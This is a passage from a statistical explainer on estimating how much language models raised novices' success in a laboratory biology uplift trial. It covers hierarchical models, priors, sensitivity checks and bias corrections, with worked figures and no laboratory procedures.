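The researchers used all 279 successes across the five tasks in a hierarchical model, which estimates several related effects together so that the data on each effect also inform the estimates of the others. They built this model after the trial, so it wasn't part of the preregistered analysis.

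The outcomes that go into it are 765 successes and failures, one for each person on each task. The model describes the chance of each success as

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* × (1 with the models, 0 without) + *s*

Here *a* is how easy the task is, *b* is how much the models help with it, and *s* is the participant's skill. Each task has its own *a* and *b*, and each participant has one *s* for all five tasks.

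The skill term matters because the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. A model without it would treat five successes by one skilled student as five independent pieces of evidence. If everyone who produced a virus had also grown cells successfully, but success at assembling DNA was unrelated to either, about two people in each arm would have completed the core sequence. The actual numbers were four and five. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning also had about 1.9 times the odds of success at growing cells.

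The borrowing comes from partial pooling, which assumes that the five values of *b* vary around a common average and moves each estimate towards that average. This is a compromise between estimating each value separately, which ignores whatever the tasks have in common, and assuming that all five are equal, which is surely wrong. *Modeling hierarchical structures and correlation* calls partial pooling a credibility weighting technique because the data determine how much weight each subgroup gets.

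A simplified version works with log risk ratios and uses the same weight *w* as before. The average effect across tasks takes the place of zero, and *τ* is now how much the true effects differ between tasks. If *τ* is 0.3, the average ratio is 1.17 and the estimates become:

| Task | Ratio on its own | Weight on the task's own data | Ratio after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 93% | 1.06 |
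| Growing cells | 1.25 | 84% | 1.23 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 41% | 1.02 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 37% | 1.29 |
| Final measurement | 1.58 | 23% | 1.25 |

The noisy estimates change much more than the precise ones, which hardly change. The apparent harm in assembling DNA disappears, and so does roughly half of the apparent benefit in the last two tasks. The simplified version fixes *τ* in advance, but the researchers' model estimates it from the data along with the other parameters. Five tasks provide little information about how much tasks differ, so the prior for *τ* has some influence.

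The researchers chose weakly informative priors, which give little probability to absurd values without favouring any particular realistic one. For example, a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives about a 5% probability to effects that multiply or divide the odds by more than 7.

No formula gives the posterior of a model with this many unknowns, so the researchers used an algorithm that samples combinations of values in proportion to their posterior probability. They ran it four times for 2,000 steps each and discarded the first half of each run, which left 4,000 draws. Each draw is a complete set of values for the tasks, effects and people. The researchers used each draw to simulate everyone's results and computed the risk ratio between the arms. As with the beta distributions, the probability of exceeding a threshold is the share of draws in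 which the risk ratio exceeds it.

### Choosing between four models

The researchers fitted four models, with or without the skill term and with or without pooling across tasks. They chose among them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on how well it predicts each outcome from all the others. Refitting a model 765 times would be slow, so they used a standard shortcut that reweights the draws they already had.

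The score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened, so a score closer to zero is better. Dividing by the 765 outcomes and undoing the logarithm gives a typical probability for each model:

| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and pooling | −309.0 | 66.8% |
| Skill, no pooling | −310.8 | 66.6% |
| Pooling, no skill | −362.7 | 62.2% |
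| Neither | −364.9 | 62.1% |

The first model scored best, and the researchers used it for their main Bayesian estimates. But the scores strongly support only the skill term. They are almost the same with and without pooling, so the decision to use data from each task to help estimate the others rests mainly on the argument that the tasks are similar. Cross-validation also measures how well a statistical model predicts individual outcomes, and a model that does this well may still misestimate the AI models' effect.

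### From 0.79 to 1.32

For the core sequence, the chosen model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that the ratio is above 1. For a "typical" task of this kind, including one that the trial didn't test, it estimates a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

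The 1.32 could be the risk ratio for completing all three core tasks, or an average of the three tasks' separate ratios. According to the trial's methods section, the researchers simulated results "for each participant and task" and then calculated risk ratios, which fits either reading. Active Site gives the range from 0.69 to 2.4 for success at all three tasks, which favours the first reading.

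The size of the estimate also makes joint completion the more likely meaning. Anyone skilled enough to assemble DNA and produce a virus could probably grow cells without help, so the joint ratio should be close to the product of the ratios for the two harder tasks. In the simplified calculation, that product is 1.02 × 1.29, or about 1.3, while the average of the three core ratios is only 1.18. This is a rough check on a simplified model.

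The published probabilities are for exceeding 1, so a developer with a harm threshold of 2 needs a separate estimate of the chance of exceeding 2. A lognormal curve fitted to the published intervals gives a good approximation. For exceeding 1, it gives probabilities of 78% and 85%, almost exactly the published figures.

| Threshold for the risk ratio | Core sequence, counts alone | Core sequence, hierarchical model | Typical task, hierarchical model |
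|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The hierarchical model reverses the conclusion drawn from the raw counts about whether the AI models helped at all, but it hardly changes the estimated probability that they doubled success in the core sequence. The successes at separate tasks raise the central estimate, which makes a doubling more likely, but they also halve the width of the posterior on the log scale, which makes extreme values less likely. These two effects almost cancel at a threshold of 2, while the higher central estimate matters more at 1.5 and the narrower posterior matters more at 3.

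One fewer person finished with the models than without. If that was bad luck, which is easy to believe when the difference is so small, it is still right to report a benefit. It would be wrong if the models hinder people at some step in the sequence. DNA assembly is the most likely step, since the control arm did slightly better there, and pooling pulls that task's estimate up towards the others. But the difference on that task, 14 successes against 12, is too small to show whether the models hindered people.

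### Counting steps instead of successes

Scoring eight weeks of work only as success or failure ignores partial progress. In the DNA task, people succeeded if they assembled two DNA constructs without errors, and reached a milestone if they had at least one that was nearly right. With the models, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 succeeded, compared with 18 and 14 without them. Ten people with the models and four without therefore reached the milestone but did not succeed, and an analysis of success alone treats them the same as people who never started.

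The researchers therefore broke each task after the warm-up into a series of steps and recorded the furthest step that each person reached. They analysed these records with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each step *k*,

log-odds of reaching step *k* or beyond = *c* + *b* × (1 with the models, 0 without)

Each step has its own *c*, because later steps are harder to reach, but the proportional-odds assumption gives all the steps of a task the same *b*. If the models multiply the odds of reaching a step by 1.5, a 50% chance in the control arm becomes 60%, and a 10% chance becomes 14%.

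Measuring participants' progress instead of only their successes can make the estimate much more precise. With 153 people and a success rate of 6%, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.68. If the same people were spread evenly over six levels of progress, it would be about 0.28. Matching that precision with successes alone would take nearly six times as many participants. The actual participants weren't spread so evenly, so the gain was smaller.

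The researchers put the probability of a positive effect between 81% and 96% for the four tasks they analysed this way. Active Site also reports that the treatment arm did better at 16 of 17 steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Someone who never starts a task fails every step of it, so a few more people starting in one arm would put that arm ahead at every step.

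The probabilities of 81% to 96% are the chance that the models helped people get further by any amount, however small, so they are also not exceedance probabilities for a harm threshold. An analyst could use the ordinal model to work out how often the implied rate of finishing at least doubles, but that would rely on the proportional-odds assumption where it is weakest. In the DNA task, the observed odds ratio is about 1.3 for the milestone and 0.8 for success. Chance could explain the difference, but so could models that are good at helping people start and bad at helping them complete the last step, without which an attacker gains little.

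Hariri and colleagues handle graded results without this assumption. They replace the beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends it to more than two categories, and give each category a weight. An analyst could give full weight to finishing and a little to coming close, then compare the weighted averages between the arms. The weights would be hard to justify, because choosing them means judging how dangerous an almost successful attacker is.

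### What the 2.6-fold bound covers

The researchers conclude that their Bayesian estimates exclude effects above 2.6-fold. "Exclude" is a little strong, because 2.6 is the top of a 95% credible interval and there is still a 2.5% chance under the model that the ratio is higher. Their bound is for a typical task. The confidence interval for the core sequence in the raw counts also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.

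A typical task here means one that resembles the five in the trial. The researchers chose those five, so the bound applies to another task only if it is about as difficult and the models help with it about as much. Two of the five had base rates above 50%, so their success rates could not double. The ratio can rise much further on a task that almost nobody can do unaided.

The bound also applies only to these novices and these models. METR describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 that directly addresses one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The trial measured the models' capability combined with the participants' skill in using them, and 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image. The ratio could be above 2.6 for more practised users or newer models without contradicting the trial.

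A bound on the uplift for one task does not bound the uplift for a sequence of tasks, because gains compound. If uplift is a factor of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it is about 2.9 overall. A developer whose harm threshold refers to the whole sequence should use the estimate for the core sequence, which has an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That sequence did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to join the three tasks into one continuous project.

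## How far does the answer depend on the prior and the statistical model?

With an almost flat prior and a likelihood based only on the nine people who finished the core sequence, the laboratory trial gives an 8% chance that the language models doubled success. Three defensible priors give probabilities from 2% to 25%, and three defensible assumptions about how much the trial's tasks have in common give nearly the same range.

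### Three priors for one trial

The bell-curve formula in the previous section assumed a prior centred on zero. For a prior with any centre, the weights are the precisions, and a precision is one divided by the variance:

posterior precision = prior precision + data precision

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × estimate) ÷ posterior precision

The trial's log risk ratio is −0.236 with a standard error of 0.651, so the data precision is 1 ÷ 0.651², or 2.36. A sceptical prior might be centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, which puts 95% probability on a ratio between 0.38 and 2.7 before the trial. The prior precision is 4, so the posterior precision is 6.36 and the posterior mean is (4 × 0 − 2.36 × 0.236) ÷ 6.36, or −0.088. The posterior standard deviation is 1 ÷ √6.36, or 0.397. A doubling (a log ratio of 0.693) is 1.97 standard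 deviations above the mean, so the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 is 2.4%.

The third prior in this table has the same spread as the sceptical one, but its centre is 2.25, the ratio that forecasters expected before the trial:

| Prior | Chance of a doubling before the trial | Chance above 1 after it | Above 2 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, centred on 1 | 8% | 41% | 2% | under 0.001% |
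| Nearly flat | 47% | 36% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Forecasters', centred on 2.25 | 59% | 86% | 25% | 0.1% |

The trial lowers the probability of a doubling under all three priors, but it is too small to bring the three probabilities close together. FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), recommends measuring a prior's information by its effective sample size, the number of participants who would supply the same amount. Here, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 is worth about 260 participants, more than the 153 in the trial. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, all three priors would give a doubling a probability below 0.01%.

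If the prior is a bell curve centred on no effect, this trial's results give a doubling a probability of at most 8%, however wide the prior is. To get a higher figure, an analyst must have expected uplift before seeing the results, so justifying 25% requires evidence from outside the trial.

The prior could come from the on-screen trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. If that trial's estimate and interval became the prior for the laboratory trial, the probability of a doubling would be 99%. The on-screen trial would have 88% of the weight and the laboratory results only 12%, which is clearly too much weight for a trial that measured answers to questions. FDA tells drug companies to justify the relevance of any outside data and to discount it for the remaining doubt, usually by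 widening the prior. Widening this prior to a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the probability to 61%, still far above the probabilities under the other three priors.

### What the forecasters expected

The forecasters' prior comes from a companion study that Parry and colleagues ran at the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results were known, they surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts were well above the actual results, at 12% against 6.6% without the models and 27% against 5.2% with them.

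Benchmark results probably explain part of the miss. METR notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The superforecasters came closest on the success rates, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups are small, though the order of the groups held in over three-quarters of their resampled versions of the survey. For a prior on the risk ratio, however, the order reverses. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.33, nearer to the observed 0.79 than the superforecasters' 2. With the same spread as before, a prior centred on the virologists' ratio gives a 7% chance of a doubling, and one centred on the superforecasters' ratio gives 19%. Being good at forecasting success rates is evidently not the same as being good at forecasting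 uplift, at least on this one occasion. (A ratio of two medians also isn't the median of the forecasters' own ratios, which would make a better centre.)

The best argument for using forecasts is that someone other than the developer makes them before anyone has seen the results. Forecasters also draw on knowledge that no formula contains, such as how often beginners ruin a procedure.

The argument against is that forecasters seem to consistently overestimate effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's own paper, cites research by Della Vigna and Vivalt in which forecasters of social science experiments did so on average. If forecasters in a safety trial erred upwards out of prudence, a reader couldn't tell how much of the 25% was belief and how much was prudence. A developer who wants to be prudent can act at a lower probability instead.

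The centre of the prior comes from the survey, but its standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption. Disagreement between forecasters doesn't show how wide the prior should be, because forecasters can give similar estimates while each is very unsure. A survey meant to produce a prior should ask each person for a range for the ratio itself.

After 65 of the forecasters had learned the result, Parry and colleagues surveyed them again. They now expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Using these figures as a prior for the original trial would count the same nine successes twice, but they could be a prior for the next trial.

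The survey also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the result, but would be 0.7% if a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. So the forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with roughly double the risk, no doubt partly because many such outbreaks wouldn't involve novices. An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters a similar question about epidemics, given various model capabilities. Answers like these can inform a harm threshold, but they aren't priors for a trial's risk ratio.

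### A sceptical prior is not a cautious one

In drug trials, a sceptical prior is the careful choice. FDA suggests it where, for instance, several related drugs have already failed, because it makes a claim of benefit harder to support. In an uplift trial, the same prior makes a model easier to clear because it favours low estimates of uplift. Calling it "conservative" is therefore misleading in an uplift trial, where the dangerous error is to underestimate the effect.

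FDA also describes a compromise called a mixture prior, which is a weighted average of several priors. The data then shift the weight towards the priors that predicted them better. If an analyst starts with equal weights on the sceptical prior and the forecasters' prior, the weights become 68% and 32%, because the observed ratio of 0.79 is about twice as probable under the sceptical prior. The probability of a doubling is then 9%. A mixture is a sensible main analysis when informed people disagree, as long as the report also gives the probability under each prior separately, which is 2% for the sceptical prior and 25% for the forecasters' prior.

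### The same trial under another model

The likelihood is a choice too. The researchers' hierarchical model and the counts alone disagree about whether there was any uplift (78% against 36%) but nearly agree about a doubling. Above 5 they differ most of all. The counts give 0.2%, while a bell curve fitted to the hierarchical model's published interval gives 0.0006%, which is smaller by a factor of almost 400. (The comparison is like for like only if that interval describes success at all three core tasks, which is the likelier reading.)

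It would be a mistake to treat the agreement at 2 as a sign that the answer is robust, because the two effects that cancel there both depend on how strongly the model pools the tasks. In the simplified pooling calculation from the previous section, *τ* is how much the true log ratios vary between tasks. If the ratio for the core sequence is roughly the product of the ratios for the two harder tasks, and their errors are independent, the results are:

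| *τ* | Central estimate | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 87% | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 76% | 15% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 72% | 19% | 0.2% |

The central estimate hardly moves, but the probability of a doubling rises from 2% to 19%. The results on the five tasks are about 2.6 times as likely if *τ* is 0.1 as if it is 0.3, and seven times as likely as if it is 0.5. This evidence is fairly weak, so the prior for *τ* can easily outweigh it, yet readers tend to look only for the prior on uplift.

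The researchers report that their three other models gave broadly consistent pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. Their code is public, so anyone can repeat the analysis with other priors.

Pooling also assumes that the effects are exchangeable, meaning that nobody has grounds, before seeing the data, to expect one to be larger than another. FDA gives the example of a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule, where the assumption fails because doctors would expect the drug to work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule. The assumption may also fail for the trial's tasks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, chat transcripts show that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the AI models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. A specialist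 might have predicted that difference. A statistical model that treats the two tasks as exchangeable raises the DNA estimate with evidence from a task on which the AI models were more useful. Using the DNA task's own ratio of 0.85 instead lowers the central estimate for the core sequence from about 1.3 to 1.1.

### Hierarchical models for evaluation data

The UK AI Security Institute has published *HiBayES*, a general toolkit for this kind of modelling. In it, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue for probabilistic criteria when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the limit is 25% correct answers, hardly anyone would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous. Their statistical models estimate repeats, questions, topics and domains together, and they recommend this approach especially when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

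One of their examples shows how much the statistical model's structure can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the answers is 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains. If a threshold were set at 75%, the average would be above it and the hierarchical estimate below it. Both calculations are correct, but the average weights every question equally while the hierarchical model weights the domains equally, so the evaluator has to decide which quantity the threshold refers to.

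The example also shows that a prior can look mild and still be strong. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but their prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, and the gap between the two domains was about 1.8. Thousands of answers easily overcome such a prior, but in a trial with nine successes it would pull the tasks' estimates almost completely together, much as in the first row of the *τ* table.

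One of their rules would be risky in an uplift trial. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of the models' credible intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose that 3 of 20 people succeed with a model and 200 of 2,000 succeed without it. The control arm's interval, roughly 9% to 11%, lies well inside the treatment arm's, roughly 5% to 36%, so the arms count as equivalent under the rule. But with flat priors, there is a 37% chance that the model at least doubled the success rate. Having fewer people in the treatment arm widens its interval, which makes it easier for the arms to count as equivalent.

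### Why small probabilities are the least reliable

A developer may care most about a very large uplift, such as a factor of 5, because the harm would be greatest. The calculated probability of such a large uplift also depends most on assumptions, because almost none of the data bear directly on it.

**The tail of the prior.** A bell curve gives very little probability to extreme effects. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom can match the middle half of the sceptical prior while giving extreme effects far more probability, and no trial of this size can show which tail is right. Replacing the bell curve with the *t* distribution leaves the probability of a doubling at 2.4% but raises the probability of a ratio above 5 more than tenfold, from 0.0009% to 0.011%.

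The probability of a very large uplift is sensitive to the width of the posterior. If the hierarchical model's posterior were about a quarter wider on the log scale, with the same centre, the chance of a doubling would rise from 7% to 13%, but the chance of a ratio above 5 would rise about 50-fold from 0.0006%. That 0.0006% is extrapolated from a published 95% interval. The researchers' 4,000 posterior draws could not confirm it, because at that probability only about one such analysis in 40 would contain any draw above 5. Such a result is better reported as "under 0.1%".

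**Dependence between tasks.** The ratios for the three core tasks are 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54, which multiply to 1.62. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, 1.62 would be the estimate for the whole sequence, with a 35% chance of a doubling and a 2% chance of a ratio above 5. The observed ratio for the sequence was 0.79. The tasks were closely linked, because skilled people did well at several of them and nobody could attempt virus production without first growing cells. When the same few people pass every stage, gains at separate stages don't compound as they would if the tasks were independent.

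In trials that score written plans, the scores also depend on how severe the graders are. Suppose that each arm produces 40 plans, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the harm threshold is a gain of 10 points, and the observed gain is 2. Ignoring differences between graders gives a standard error of 4.5 and, with a flat prior, a 4% chance that the true gain exceeds the threshold. If four graders score one arm, a different four score the other, and graders' severity has a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is 7.2 and the chance is 13%. Ignoring the graders would also make the probability of a gain above 20 points about 200 times too small. Having the same graders score both arms largely cancels the differences in severity, and is easier than correcting for them in the analysis.

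Active Site writes that its results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". If "large" means at least fivefold, the claim holds up well. The probability of such an effect is at most 0.2% under each of the three main priors, and about 2% even under the widened prior from the on-screen trial. The claim doesn't depend on whether the true figure is 0.2% or 0.0006%.

### What to report

A single exceedance probability does not show how much the answer depends on the prior and the statistical model. A developer can show this dependence without much extra work. Most of what follows is already in the FDA draft, which Ji summarises as calling for explicit criteria, justified priors, advance simulation and transparent computing.

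The developer should fix the priors before anyone sees the results, and publish its reasons for choosing them. At least one prior should be sceptical, and at least one should reflect the outside evidence that the AI model is dangerous. The same document should name the main likelihood model and the alternatives, including the prior for how much tasks may differ.

The results should then include the exceedance probability for every combination. For a doubling in the running example, the table is:

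| Prior | Counts alone | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Nearly flat | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Forecasters' | 25% | 14% |

The right-hand column assumes that the published interval came from the data alone, which is only approximately true. In this table, the answer depends more on the prior than on the statistical model, and the choice of statistical model matters only to someone who expected uplift.

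The next step is to find the prior that would reverse the conclusion. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if the probability of a doubling reaches 10%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior would have to be centred on a ratio of at least 1.5 to reach that threshold using the counts alone, or at least 1.9 using the hierarchical model. For a doubling to be more likely than not in the counts-only analysis, the centre would have to be about 3.5. Readers can compare these figures with their own expectations more easily than they can judge whether 0.5 is a reasonable standard deviation.

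Predictive checks test whether the assumptions could plausibly have produced the data. Before the trial, an analyst runs a prior predictive check by simulating results from the prior. The flat prior on success rates does poorly on this check because it makes every number of successes in the control arm, from 0 to 76, equally likely, so on average it predicts that half the novices will finish. After the trial, the analyst can compare the same simulations with the data to see whether the prior conflicts with them. A ratio as low as 0.79 would occur about 10% of the time under the forecasters' prior, which is unremarkable, but 2% of the time under the widened prior from the on-screen trial, which is a good reason to doubt that prior's relevance.

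A posterior predictive check compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. A model that treats the tasks as independent predicts that two or three people across both arms would finish the core sequence. Nine did, and under that model the chance of that many is about one in a thousand. This is reason enough to reject the 35% figure from that model and leave it out of the table. Without such checks, a sensitivity analysis can overstate the uncertainty in a result by treating models that fit the data poorly the same as those that fit well.

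### Can a developer pick the prior that clears its model?

One objection to using Bayesian methods here is that the prior is subjective and the developer has a financial interest in the result. A developer that wants a low estimate can choose a sceptical prior and describe it as good statistical practice.

Luettgau and colleagues answer that a prior is at least stated openly, so others can criticise it, and that some priors are clearly more plausible than others. They also point out that conventional tests require the researcher to choose a significance level. The trials covered here involved many such choices. Whether OpenAI's accuracy result was significant depended on its correction for 50 tests. Active Site's researchers registered a one-sided *z*-test, then switched to Fisher's exact test because too few people had finished the core sequence for the *z*-test to be reliable. They switched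 before they knew who had been in which arm, and it was the right decision. But on the cell-growing task, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059 and the *z*-test in its simplest form gives 0.04, so the same counts would have been significant under the original plan. The researchers also decided not to correct for testing several tasks, and they relaxed the success criterion for one task after the trial had ended, again before unblinding.

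Choosing a prior is still more dangerous than choosing a significance level. A company that tested at an unconventional significance level would have to explain why, but there is no convention yet for uplift priors, and in a small trial the prior can affect the result more than the data do.

A biased prior is fairly easy to spot, though. To bring the probability of a doubling below 1% from these counts, a developer using a prior centred on no effect would need a standard deviation of about 0.37. That prior gives a doubling only a 3% chance before the trial begins. Outsiders can ask why the developer was so confident, and why it ran the trial if it was. A biased choice elsewhere in the model, such as the prior for *τ*, is harder to spot because it looks like a technical setting, yet it can move the answer just as far. An outside body should therefore set the priors, or at least approve them,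 before the trial begins, and the developer should release the data so that others can rerun the analysis with their own priors.

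## How can a trial's biases, and the age of the models it tested, be built into the estimate?

The probabilities calculated so far allow for chance and the choice of prior and statistical model, but they all assume that the trial measured the quantity a developer needs. The laboratory trial gave novices language models from mid-2025, while a developer deciding on a release in late 2026 wants to know what a determined group could do with a newer model.

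An analyst can estimate the gap between what the trial measured and what the developer wants to know, then add that estimate, with its uncertainty, to the calculation. In the running example, a modest allowance for the gap raises the probability of a doubling from about 8% to 19%.

### Which way the errors run

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, deal with the same problem in medicine, where the available trials often tested the wrong dose or the wrong patients. They first imagine a perfect version of each trial. An internal bias is a difference between the real trial and its perfect version. An external bias is a difference between the perfect version and the question that the decision-maker wants answered. Sorted in this way, the main biases in uplift trials are:

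| Source of bias | Kind | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| People in the control arm secretly use AI | Internal | Too low |
| People drop out | Internal | Depends on who leaves |
| Fluent text sways the graders | Internal | Too high |
| People with the model expect to do well and try harder | Internal | Usually too high |
| People use the model badly (weak elicitation) | External | Too low |
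| The model refuses requests | External | Too low for a stolen or unprotected model |
| The time limit is short | External | Too high if the control arm would catch up, too low if people need time to learn the model |
| Participants differ from real attackers or don't much care | External | Unclear, often too low |
| The task leaves out hard steps | External | Too high if the model can't help with those steps, too low if it can |

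Most of these problems come up in the 16 interviews that Paskov and colleagues held in July and August 2025. The studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and seven looked at worst-case misuse. While one interviewee was planning a cybersecurity study, a public model that had been running code and installing tools began to refuse far more often, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update like that reaches all participants at once, the arms are still comparable, but the result describes a product that changed partway through the trial.

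Another interviewee expected much more cheating than in drug trials, where a control patient probably can't get the drug. Paying participants for success brings their motivation closer to an attacker's, but it also gives the control arm more reason to cheat. Participants also know whether they have the model, so some of the measured uplift may come from their expectations. Real users have expectations too, and Paskov and colleagues let researchers decide whether to treat this effect as a flaw or as part of realistic use.

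Interviews can show that a bias occurs, but not how large it is. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so developers' own trials may have different problems.

Dropout can make a trial show uplift when there is none. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed in each arm, but 10 of those who fail in the treatment arm leave early and the researchers exclude them. The success rates become 10 of 40 and 10 of 50, a ratio of 1.25. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure avoids this, but it miscounts people who would have succeeded if they had stayed.

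Fluent text can bias scores wherever people grade prose. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, responses averaged 92 words with language models and 41 without. Those written with models also contained more step-by-step lists, so a grader who wasn't told which arm an answer came from could often guess.

### From a list of worries to a correction

The simplest way to adjust for a bias is to add something to the log risk ratio:

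true log ratio = observed log ratio + correction

A positive correction means the trial understated uplift. Turner and colleagues treat the bias as something the trial added to the truth, so their signs are reversed. Nobody knows the exact correction, so the analyst gives it a mean and a standard deviation. If several biases are independent, their means and variances can each be summed.

Turner and colleagues get these numbers from people who know the subject. One assessor fills in a checklist of possible flaws in the trial, and the group agrees on it. Each assessor then works alone and marks a 67% range for each bias, which is a range they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Turner and colleagues prefer this to a 95% range because people are better at judging moderate certainty than near-certainty. On the log scale, the middle of the range becomes the mean and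 half its width becomes the standard deviation. Ideally the assessors don't know the trial's results, which might affect how they judge its flaws.

Here is an invented set of judgements for the laboratory trial:

| Source of bias | True ratio ÷ measured ratio (67% range) | Mean correction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak use of the models | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Low motivation and dropout | 0.9 to 1.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
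| Hidden AI use in the control arm | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Extra effort from people who expect AI to help | 0.9 to 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The observed log ratio was −0.236, with a standard error of 0.651. The correction moves the centre to −0.236 + 0.3 = 0.064, a ratio of 1.07, and raises the standard deviation to √(0.651² + 0.3²) = 0.717. A doubling is then (0.693 − 0.064) ÷ 0.717 = 0.88 standard deviations above the centre. With a nearly flat prior, the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 is therefore 19%, and the probability that it exceeds 5 rises from 0.2% to 1.6%.

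The biases may not be independent, because a participant who cares little about the task probably also makes little effort to learn to use the model. If the first two corrections had a correlation of 0.5, the total standard deviation would be 0.36, and the probability of a doubling would be 20%. The change is small because chance is still the main source of uncertainty in a trial with nine successes.

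Some biases scale with the effect. If half the treatment arm never opened the model, the trial would measure roughly half the effect, or zero if the model had no effect. Turner and colleagues call these proportional biases and adjust for them by multiplication. Multiplying the running example's log ratio by 1.5 moves the estimate further below zero, from −0.236 to −0.354. But it also increases the standard error to 0.977, so the probability of a doubling rises to 14%.

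Weak elicitation could cause a proportional or an additive bias. The bias is proportional if every participant got two-thirds of the available help. But if they all missed the one technique that makes the model useful, the measured effect could be zero while the true effect is large, and only an additive correction can account for that.

### Why the estimate gets wider

If the analyst knew the exact size of a bias, the correction would move the estimate and leave its width alone. Doubt about the size has to widen it as well. How much this matters depends on the size of the trial:

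| Successes | Probability of a doubling, no correction | Moved only | Moved and widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 77 against 5 of 76 | 8% | 17% | 19% |
| 480 of 2,000 against 400 of 2,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 25% |

The large invented trial nearly ruled out a doubling, but only if we assume it had no biases of unknown size. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty about bias. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3, the trial's 4,000 participants provide about as much information as 150 would in a trial without that uncertainty.

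Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women whose blood type can conflict with their baby's. The researchers themselves served as the four assessors. Adjusting for all biases changed the pooled odds ratio from 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimate moved by about 10%, while its variance almost tripled. The largest study was affected most, and the additive corrections alone nearly doubled its standard error. The treatment still looked clearly effective, and the odds ratios based on each assessor's separate judgements ranged only from 0.25 to 0.31.

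Readers who see only the unadjusted result have to adjust it in their heads. Greenland (2005), in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, warns that such informal judgements often go wrong when standard errors are small, which is when a result looks most convincing.

### When people ignore their assignment

Hidden AI use in the control arm has a formula of its own, because researchers can measure who used the model:

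effect of use = (success rate in treatment arm − success rate in control arm) ÷ (share of treatment arm using the model − share of control arm using it)

In the earlier example of cheating, the true success rates are 20% without the model and 40% with it, and secret use by a fifth of the control arm raises that arm's rate to 24%. The effect of assignment is therefore 16 percentage points, and the difference in use between the arms is 80 points. Dividing 16 by 0.8 recovers the true effect of 20 points. The formula also covers people in the treatment arm who never open the model.

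The correction needs several assumptions besides random assignment. Assignment must affect success only through use of the model, which fails if people become discouraged when they learn they are in the control arm. Nobody may do the opposite of what they are told, using the model only when it is forbidden. The records of who used the model must also be accurate. If half the cheats in the example go undetected, the difference in use appears to be 90 points and the corrected effect is 17.8.

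The result also applies only to people whose use of the model depends on their assignment. People who would use it regardless of assignment cancel out of the calculation, though they might matter most in a safety trial. And the formula treats use as yes or no, so someone who typed one question counts the same as someone who worked with the model every day.

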